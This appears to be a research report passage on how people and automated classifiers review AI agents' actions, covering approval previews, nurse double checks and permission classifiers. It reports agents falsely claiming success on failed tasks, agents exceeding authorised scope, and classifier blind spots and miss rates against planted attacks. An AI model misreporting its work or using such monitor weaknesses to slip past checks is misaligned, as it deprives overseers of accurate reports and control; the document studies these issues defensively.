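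Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write simple, confidently worded plans that tired people approve quickly but that are no safer.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions within a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is a reason to expect adaptation to be difficult, but it doesn't show that people can't improve. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed a larger share of silent defects after they were told how well their first solutions had worked.

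Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because a tired person has to read them too. That seems right, since 42% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

The argument is strongest on the loss of skill, which researchers have studied in several kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite no experiment that directly tested whether months of approving an agent's actions make someone worse at spotting dangerous ones, so that claim is less certain. Still, a design that only removes prompts could leave people unaware of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the related changes together, which keeps the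 person informed with fewer interruptions.

### A procedure for routing actions

Several proposals base the level of review on an action's consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that read-only steps may need no interruption, while steps that change something may need confirmation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk navigation and checking it later, and using a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions.

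Claude Code's automatic mode already works somewhat like this. It can read and search files without approval, and it can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control. Most other actions go to an automated check.

The procedure below combines these ideas with the distinctions practitioners make. It is an inference from the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

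1. **Work out the effect.** Judge an action by what it will do, not by the name of the command. If the command runs a script, inspect the script. If several commands run together, treat them as one action. If the effect is still unclear, assume it is irreversible.
2. **Check whether someone can undo it.** A backup counts only if someone has restored data from it successfully. Treat sending a message or exposing a password as irreversible.
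3. **Check its reach.** An edit to the user's own copy of a file affects only that user. A change to a shared server could affect colleagues or customers.
4. **Check whether it fits the task.** The user should have asked for this kind of action on this target. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly include the copies that colleagues share.

| Possible harm | Clearly part of the task | Not clearly part of the task |
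|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | Run it and keep a log | Run it and include it in a later batch review |
| Reversible, affects other people | Ask once for a group of related actions | Ask about this action |
| Irreversible | Ask every time | Block it until the user gives a new instruction |

Suppose the engineer asks an agent to remove Alder's database. The agent can list the databases and edit its own copy of the configuration without asking. It has to ask before it runs the command that deletes the database, and the prompt shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" option. If the command would delete Birch's database instead, the program should block it because it doesn't fit the task.

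The program can do this only if it has information showing that database 0417 belongs to Birch. Otherwise the deletion looks like part of the task, and the engineer gets an ordinary prompt. The fit check is the weakest part of the procedure because it depends on interpreting both the request and the target correctly.

The firm could also keep deleted databases for 30 days, similar to the soft deletes that Atlassian required after its outage. Making an action reversible reduces the need for prompts and limits the damage when a reviewer mistakenly approves it.

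### What fewer prompts would have to achieve

Suppose 100 people each answer 200 prompts a day. That is 20,000 prompts a day, as many as the team in the earlier example had in a month. If one action in 1,000 is again dangerous and people catch 13.6% of them, Anthropic's rate, about 17 of the 20 dangerous actions each day would go through.

Now suppose the firm routes actions so that people see far fewer prompts. Let r be the share of dangerous actions that still reach a person, and c the share of those that people stop. Without any other check,

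dangerous actions that go through each day = 20 × (1 − r × c)

The new system does better only if r × c is more than 0.136. If 90% of dangerous actions still reach a person, people have to catch more than 15% of the ones they see, and if only half do, more than 27%.

| Dangerous actions that reach a person | Go through at a 17% catch rate | At 30% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.6 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
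| 90% | 16.9 | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| 70% | 17.6 | 15.8 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 18.3 | 17.0 | 14.0 |

The 17% column matches how well Anthropic's testers did early in a session. Even if seeing fewer prompts kept everyone that alert all day, the improvement would be tiny, and it would disappear if routing hid more than a fifth of the dangerous actions from reviewers. For a larger improvement, people would have to review each prompt better than the testers did when they were fresh.

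A higher base rate might help. If each person saw ten prompts a day and 90% of the dangerous actions still reached someone, 18 out of 1,000 prompts would be dangerous. That rate, 1.8%, is 18 times the original base rate but still within the range where people miss many targets in visual search experiments. The average person would see a dangerous prompt once every five or six days.

People would also have more time for each decision. At eight seconds each, roughly the average in Yan's per-action group, 200 prompts take about 27 minutes. With only ten prompts, people could spend two minutes and 40 seconds on each in the same total time, which is enough to look up who owns database 0417. But they may not use the time this way. When Yan's model-review group answered ten prompts instead of 18, they didn't block a larger share of the overreach.

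If 90% of dangerous actions still reached people, they would have to catch about 63% of those to halve the number that go through. Yan's per-action group blocked slightly less, 60% of overreach, and its task was probably easier.

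## Deciding what the preview should show

The share of mistakes reviewers catch depends partly on what the preview shows. Researchers have tested a few preview features, mostly in small studies and often several at once. Support for the others comes from evidence in older trades or from reasoning about how mistakes happen.

### Effects or commands

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval prompts, each with 20 volunteers. The first had only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also had the user's original restriction and a complete log of earlier steps, in order. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but a statement above the buttons combined them to describe the action's effect. In the invoice example, the statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive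 it. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the user's restriction.

| What reviewers saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, original restriction and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

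Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The gain from stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, reviewers who saw the combined effect approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often than those with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with either display.

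The false alarm rate also rose, though possibly by chance. If both changes are real, the tradeoff between them matters more when errors are rare. In the earlier example of routed actions, 18 out of 1,000 prompts were dangerous. With the fullest display, people would catch five or six more of these than with the short description, but they would also reject about 57 more correct actions. That may be worthwhile for irreversible actions, since someone can reconsider a rejection but can't always recover a deleted database.

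In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) tested describing a transaction's effects in plain language in cryptocurrency wallets. Wallet owners decide whether to approve, or "sign", requests from other programs, and they can't reverse the resulting transactions. The usual screen shows technical fields that few people understand. In a preliminary study, 30 people hardly distinguished between a request to spend an unlimited amount of their money, which 40% approved, and one with a normal limit, which 43% approved.

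The main study had 128 experienced wallet users judge six requests each. Half saw the usual screen, and the other half saw the same screen with an explanation of what would happen if they signed. Approval of an unlimited-spending request fell from 36.5% to 9.8%, and approval of a fraudulent request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. The statistical test reported for these two requests covers only 103 people. Approval of a harmless login request rose from 61.5% to 86.3%, so the new screen didn't simply make people reject everything.

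The explanations came with colored labels for low, medium and high risk, so the study can't show how much the wording helped by itself. In their comments, 48 of the 64 people with the new screen mentioned the risk labels and only 12 mentioned the explanations. A label may have been enough for many of them. Labels would be less useful for an agent's actions, because a program that can reliably label an action as dangerous could block it without asking anyone.

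Together, the two studies give moderate support for putting the effect first. The exact command should still be available below it so reviewers can check whether the stated effect is right.

### Names or identifiers

No experiment appears to have tested whether recognizable names help people review an agent's actions. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where displaying patients' photographs and having clinicians retype patients' initials were associated with fewer orders placed for the wrong patient.

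People may look at an identifier without being able to judge whether it is correct. In Qin and Duan's survey of 50 wallet users, 71% said they checked the recipient's address, which is a long string of letters and digits. But 64% mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, and only 32% relied on data they could verify. An engineer who reads "0417" in a preview may also be unable to tell whether it is correct.

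The program should look up the name in the firm's records when it makes the preview. If the agent supplies the name instead, the agent could attach "Alder" to Birch's number, and the preview would look correct. A second detail, such as the account's status or the date of last use, helps when two customers have similar names or the reviewer has never heard of either. Atlassian's reviewers would also have needed to see the type of object.

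### The full list or a summary

A full record contains more of the evidence but takes longer to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this trade-off, all using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, with a detailed record of the agent's steps and screenshots. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, but 16 of the 31 attempts that reached a result were still wrong. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Participants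 complained that the record was long, repetitive and hard to return to after working on something else.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which people read after the agent had finished. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display explained the answer in words, with links to screenshots. A specification display had a checklist of requirements for the answer and a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants could still open the full record.

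| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price. But each display came with different tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The ranking is a reason to test specifications further, but it doesn't show that they work better.

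In the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants used both this display and the ordinary record, and they again reviewed the work after the agent had finished. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of only two judgements out of 48.

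The published averages imply that even this small gain came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, and they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

When participants missed an error, they were also more confident in their judgement with the new display than with the old one (an average of 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64), though the study was too small to give a precise estimate. A plausible cause is that the new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

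Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied finished answers, so their findings may not apply to pending actions. The results do suggest that adding a linked checklist to a full record can save reviewers time and make them more confident without helping them catch more errors. A designer who measured only speed and satisfaction would have considered the new display a success.

A preview of a bulk change can be shorter if it shows the rule behind the change. For example, when a formula changes 500 cells, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, recommend showing the formula with an explanation instead of highlighting every cell. This makes a wrong formula easier to spot, but the formula could be right for 499 cells and wrong for one with unusual data. A safer preview would also list any unusual results and let the reviewer open the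 full list of changed cells.

### Review at each decision

Sabouri and colleagues also question whether people should review work only after it is finished. They built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses when it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it changes. The user can ask about the step or correct it before the agent continues. If the agent has picked the wrong price column, the user can see the mistake before it spreads to several totals and a chart.

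Sixteen people each did one task with PISTA and one with an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarized them. They understood the work better with PISTA, giving an average of 4.38 relevant details when asked what the agent had done and why, compared with 2.94 for the other agent. They also wrote shorter instructions and felt more in control with PISTA.

The evidence that they caught more errors is weaker. Sessions with PISTA uncovered an average of 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 with the other agent, but these figures include issues that the software found. People completed 53% of the required subtasks with PISTA and 50% without it. Both differences may be due to chance. PISTA also added several other features, including a list of requirements and a way to compare alternative versions, so any improvement may not be due to the pauses.

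One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they didn't need to check as thoroughly. That could be a problem if the trust comes from watching the agent work rather than from finding that its steps are correct.

The study supports involving people in decisions that shape later work, mainly because being involved helps them understand that work. It doesn't support a pause before every command, since PISTA groups minor operations into one step. The tasks also took only about 15 minutes. Over a whole day, even well-chosen pauses could become as repetitive as the permission prompts that Anthropic's testers approved.

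### The agent's account or computed output

An agent's description of its own action is an unreliable preview, even when it is fluent and plain, because it will repeat any mistake the agent has made. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in the record of a food order that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two of them.

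Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, measured how often an agent's final report was wrong across 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 tasks but claimed success in 64 of them, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven failures, six ended when the agent ran out of steps and one when a content filter stopped it. The agent had a way to declare failure but never used it.

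The agent's claims of success gave the user almost no information about whether a task had succeeded. The agent made 331 such claims, of which 80.7% were true. It succeeded on 80.3% of all tasks, so a user who assumed every task had succeeded would have been right about as often. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was trying to deceive anyone. Its reasoning during failed tasks often included doubts that were missing from the final claim.

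These were reports on finished work from one system, so they don't show how often agents misdescribe an action they are about to take. Research on agents' descriptions of code changes is more encouraging. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that the descriptions generally matched the changes, while *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual edits better than people did but were worse at summarizing a whole change. Both measured how similar the text was to the code, so a description could score well and still leave out the one line that deletes a server. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines descriptions that don't match the code and warns that agents can make incorrect statements about their own work.

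Text that an agent has read can also influence what it says about an action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* describes this text as a mix of trusted and untrusted material.

Alternatively, a separate program can work out the effect from the pending action itself. Terraform does this when it computes a plan. The system built by Hossain and colleagues records the agent's operations and tracks which files came from which data, without using the agent's explanation. In a separate test, it identified 107 of 120 actions that broke the user's restrictions, missed seven, and marked six as having too little evidence to judge.

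A computed preview can therefore be wrong too, especially if its records are incomplete. When the researchers removed some of the records, the system detected only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. But a computed preview that looked up the owner independently wouldn't repeat the agent's mistake of attributing database 0417 to Alder.

Nobody has compared how many errors people catch when they see an agent's description with how many they catch when they see computed output. The volunteers in the study of four prompts always saw correct statements of the effect, and Hossain and colleagues call for a test with wrong or incomplete ones. The prescribing experiment raises concern because students missed far more errors when the software gave faulty alerts. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to put the computed effect first and show the agent's explanation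 separately, labelled as the agent's, so that reviewers can see any conflict between the two.

### Assumptions, missing information and unpredictable effects

Agents have to make choices the user didn't specify. The agent that priced the aquarium passes usually assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents could ask for different prices. Only two participants noticed this assumption. The result looked complete, so nothing prompted the others to ask about residency.

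In the later studies, participants liked having a list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Participants also wanted to know when the agent had looked for something and failed to find it. The final display therefore distinguished between requirements the answer met, those it contradicted, and those for which the agent had found no evidence. This distinction is useful for pending actions as well. For example, a preview that shows "No recent use found" should make clear whether nobody has used a database recently or the program couldn't read the usage log.

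Listing every assumption is hard. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could find choices that users should verify. One set of 100 examples came from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models saw only what happened before the objection. Even with help organizing the record, the two best of eight models pointed to relevant evidence in only 61% of the sessions.

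The researchers then added their method to a coding agent for five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an outside service had passed by reusing an old response instead of contacting the service. The agent disclosed this only with the added review. The five cases show what such a review can find, but the researchers didn't test whether people make better decisions with it. An empty list of assumptions should therefore read "none found" rather than "none".

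Some effects can't be predicted, such as how long a migration will wait for a lock. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out a similar limit: when an action depends on the result of an earlier one, the program may be unable to preview it without running the earlier one. The preview should end there and state that the person will have to approve the later action separately. This recommendation is an inference. The studies of assumptions and missing information show that people want to see them, but not how much showing them raises the catch rate.

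### Whether the action can be undone

Most of the evidence for showing whether an action is reversible comes from what people ask for. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners wanted to know whether an action could be undone and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. In *Assistant or Actor?*, students who wanted no interruption while the agent searched for files still wanted to confirm before it sent an email. That study recommends a preview and explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to other people. Neither study tested whether a notice about reversibility changes people's decisions.

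Labeling an action with a single word such as "reversible" may not tell people enough. In *Foresee*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 participants pictures and videos of what would happen next in tasks such as digital painting. Someone who paints a sun directly onto the background gets the same picture as someone who puts it on a separate layer, but can't move it later without repainting the sky. The researchers found in interviews that people could match the visible result without understanding what it would allow them to do later. The same could happen with a deletion that looks tidy today but removes records the firm will need at the end of the year.

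The preview should therefore show what someone could restore, by when, and what would remain lost. Restoring a database from last night's backup doesn't recover this morning's orders. The program also has to check what will be left after the action. Grigorev lost his automatic backups along with his database, so a notice confirming that the backups existed would have been accurate only until the deletion.

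### A poor and a better preview of the same deletion

Suppose the firm asks an agent to delete the databases of customers who left before June. The agent writes a script that would delete 38 databases. One belongs to Birch, which switched to a new contract in May. The billing system closed Birch's old account and opened another, but both use database 0417. The old account is marked closed, so deleting the database appears to fit the request.

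A poor preview might look like this:

```
Bash command
  Delete the databases of closed accounts
  python3 cleanup.py --closed-before 2026-06-01

  [Approve]   [Approve and don't ask again]   [Reject]
```

The error is absent from this preview. The reviewer can't see how many databases the script would delete, or that Birch's is among them. A better preview of the same deletion might look like this:

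```
Delete 38 customer databases

You asked: "Delete the databases of customers who left
before June."

Check these first
  Birch (0417)   closed 28 May, but used yesterday
  Maple (0352)   holds more data than the other 37 combined

The other 36
  Alder (0398)   closed 3 March, last used 2 March
  Ash (0121)     closed 9 January, last used 8 January
  [Show 34 more]

After deletion
  36 databases can be restored until 4 January
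  2 have no backup and can't be restored:
    Birch (0417), Maple (0352)

Not known
  Whether other programs still use these databases

Agent's explanation: "Removes data left by closed accounts."
[Show the exact operations]

[Delete exactly these 38]   [Change the list]   [Reject]
```

The reviewer can now infer the error by asking why a customer who left in May was using the database yesterday. They don't need to remember Birch's number or know about the new contract.

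The firm could produce this preview in four steps:

1. The agent submits a list of 38 identifiers and the operation it wants to perform. It doesn't have permission to delete the databases itself.
2. A separate program looks up each identifier in the customer records, the usage log and the backup system. If one of these is unavailable, the preview includes that fact.
3. The program applies rules that the firm wrote beforehand. For example, it moves a database to the top if anyone has used it in the past month or if it is unusually large.
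4. When the person approves, the program deletes only the databases on the saved list. Just before each deletion, it checks that the account status, last use and backup status are still the same. If any has changed, it stops and makes a new preview.

The fourth step prevents the agent from getting approval for one action and carrying out another. It also catches some stale previews, including those made stale by changes to the live system that Terraform's check of a saved plan would miss. The database's status could still change in the brief gap between the last check and the deletion, so the database itself should refuse the deletion if that happens, where it supports this.

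"Change the list" lets the reviewer remove Birch and get a new preview for the remaining 37. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants wanted options like this besides accepting or rejecting an action. Without it, a reviewer who finds one bad item among 38 has to reject the 37 good ones too and ask the agent to start again.

| Feature | Tested or inferred | Closest evidence |
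|---|---|---|
| Effect in plain language | Tested, but not in isolation from other changes | Wallet requests had risk labels too; the extra gain in agent prompts was uncertain |
| Original request beside the action | Tested only together with a full log | The two together were associated with a higher catch rate |
| Count and named targets | Inferred | Photographs and identity checks in hospitals |
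| Surprising items first | Inferred | One of two bugs in a code review was easier to find in the first file |
| Computed effect instead of the agent's account | Inferred | Agents' false claims of success; no comparison of reviewers' catch rates |
| Unknowns and missing information | Inferred | Participants asked for them in small studies |
| What can't be undone | Inferred | Preferences of practitioners and students |
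| Approval tied to the exact action | Inferred | Hossain and colleagues built it into their system but didn't test it separately |

The list of surprising items may be the riskiest of these features. It depends on rules that someone wrote in advance, and a wrong deletion that doesn't match any rule will be among "the other 36". Reviewers may then check only the two items at the top, as developers seemed to do with GPT-4's code review. An experiment could test this by planting one error that the rules flag and one that they don't, then comparing how often people catch the second error with and without the list at the top.

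## Adding a second reviewer or an automated check

If one reviewer misses many errors, the obvious remedy is to add a second check, either another person or a program that blocks dangerous actions. How much this helps depends on how many of the missed errors the second check catches.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose one check catches a share a of errors and another catches a share b. An error gets through only if both miss it. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, then

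combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, uses the same reasoning in *Independent Double Checks*. In its example, a check that catches 95% of errors would cut an error rate of one in 10 to one in 200.

The formula overestimates how many errors two reviewers catch together when both find the same errors difficult, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard, and each catches 25%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. But together they catch almost all of the easy errors and only 44% of the hard ones, so they catch 72% of all errors, not the 84% the formula gives.

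According to ISMP, if a nurse miscalculates a dose, a colleague who repeats the calculation will rarely make the same mistake, but a confusing drug label may mislead them both. Similarly, if a plan identifies a database only by the number 0417, two engineers may make the same mistake because neither can tell that the database belongs to Birch.

Reviewers may also try less hard when they know that someone else will check. If the first reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, and the second catches 30% of what the first missed, the pair catches 58%, slightly less than the 60% that one reviewer would catch alone.

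### Double checks by nurses

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, and a randomised simulation published in March 2026 tested them. The researchers put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals into pairs for 41 two-hour sessions and planted errors in the medicines they had to give. Each pair worked both with a single nurse checking each medicine and with two nurses checking it separately, in random order.

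Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%. After adjustment, the relative improvement was 11% but could plausibly have been as small as 1%. The last column below shows what the formula predicts if both nurses in a pair would catch the same share of errors when working alone.

| Nurses | Single check | Double check | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
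| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Experienced nurses gained almost as much as the formula predicts. Early-career nurses gained nothing, and the apparent fall in their catch rate could be due to chance.

Reduced effort probably explains part of this. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers saw this as a sign of social loafing, in which people do less when they share a task. Each nurse may assume that the other will catch anything they miss. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

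An earlier trial found larger gains. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested emergency and critical care nurses in a simulated case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses checking alone caught the wrong vial 54% of the time, and nurses checking in pairs caught it every time. They could detect a wrong dose only by calculating the correct one from the patient's weight, and nurses alone caught that error 9% of the time, compared with 33% for pairs.

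Both double-check rates are higher than the 79% (vial) and 17% (dose) expected if the two nurses caught errors independently, but with only 43 pairs, chance could account for much of the difference. The dose result is still a warning about relying on a second person, since two-thirds of the pairs missed the error. If every double check worked that badly, ISMP's error rate of one in 10 would fall only to about one in 15.

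In ordinary work, the second check is rarely independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses on the wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, with no sharing of information beforehand. The nurses checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5%, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as which drug to expect.

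These double checks had no clear benefit. There were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed a required double check and 71 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, errors were less common, but those nurses may have been more careful in other ways. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors. The later simulation suggests that they can, at least when experienced nurses do them separately. But in a 2016 study cited by ISMP, three-quarters of practitioners preferred to do the check together.

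ISMP also describes a simulation in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identifiers. The second reviewer of a database deletion could similarly have one specific job, such as looking up the owner of every database on the list before hearing what the first reviewer thought.

### What people catch that a classifier misses

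Unlike a human reviewer, an automated check doesn't get tired or assume that a colleague will do the work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second check is a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic ran it on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its paid testers saw in permission prompts. The published totals are enough to work out the full overlap between the classifier's decisions and the testers' decisions.

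| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. A person stopped six that the classifier missed, bringing the combined total to 943, or 89.6%. That is a gain of about half a percentage point.

People stopped 13.6% of all the commands, so if their catches were independent of the classifier's, they should have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They stopped six, or about 5%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked more like routine work. But if many testers saw the same few commands, the 116 misses may include only a handful of different ones, which would make the 5% less reliable.

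An engineer who knows that database 0417 belongs to Birch has information that the testers and the classifier lacked. The experiment doesn't show how often such an engineer would catch what the classifier misses.

### How the classifier decides

Auto mode applies any specific user-written rules before it sends an action to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier blocks some actions unless the user has clearly authorised them. These include production deployments, database migrations, `terraform destroy` and applying any plan that destroys resources.

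The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removed the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier may not see where a target came from. If the user asks the agent to remove Alder's database and the agent tries to delete 0417, the classifier can't see the customer list, which would show that 0417 isn't Alder's.

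The check has two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block too much, screens each action first. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised, missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
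| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. However, it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from under 10% to almost 30%. These tests also used an older model than the classifier's current default.

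In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A tired reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

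Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, so the difference may not be due to the classifier.

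Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and current versions of Claude Code start in this mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans the following week.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite the testers' low catch rate. It concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The classifier's misses also matter more when nobody can reverse the damage.

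### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Automated checks do much worse when a command is ordinary and only its target is wrong. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The checker allowed the agent's attempt to delete a colleague's files.

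The three checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. There was no clear statistical evidence that they could tell the two apart.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
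|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure for the original requests is higher here than in the first round because its checker is inconsistent. In three rounds, the checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

Most of the original errors came from missing information rather than poor judgement. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. A human reviewer who didn't already know the rule would have missed the error too, and adding more checkers who didn't know it wouldn't help.

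More information about the target helped only when the rule was clear. In a separate test, nine models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions under the original requests and 59% when they could also see earlier results and details such as each file's owner. When the limits were stated, the same information cut misses from 9% to 1%. For the firm's cleanup, a checker would need both a rule (delete a database only if no open account uses it) and the account records showing that Birch still uses 0417.

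Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key. A user who forgets that colleagues share a folder probably won't mention it in the rule.

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with the stronger checker. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever an action reached the second stage, and the program treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

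### Other automated supervisors

OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode is Auto-review. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can change, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer approach in four of the denied cases and had to stop and ask a person in the other three.

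Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. That is close to the classifier's 89% but far above the result for Codex in the study by Yang and colleagues, where the checker approved nearly every out-of-scope action. The tests involved different versions and different kinds of errors. A high catch rate on flagrant dangers is weak evidence that a checker will notice when an agent has the wrong customer's database. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that attackers can mislead the reviewer, and that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

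Even a checker that judges single actions well may not prevent much harm over a whole task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested models that supervise an agent as it uses a desktop computer. The best one classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly. But when it supervised 45 tasks, each with a tempting, unsafe shortcut, unsafe results fell only from 17 to 15. It turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe one, but it also halted a run that would have gone well. The model is about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

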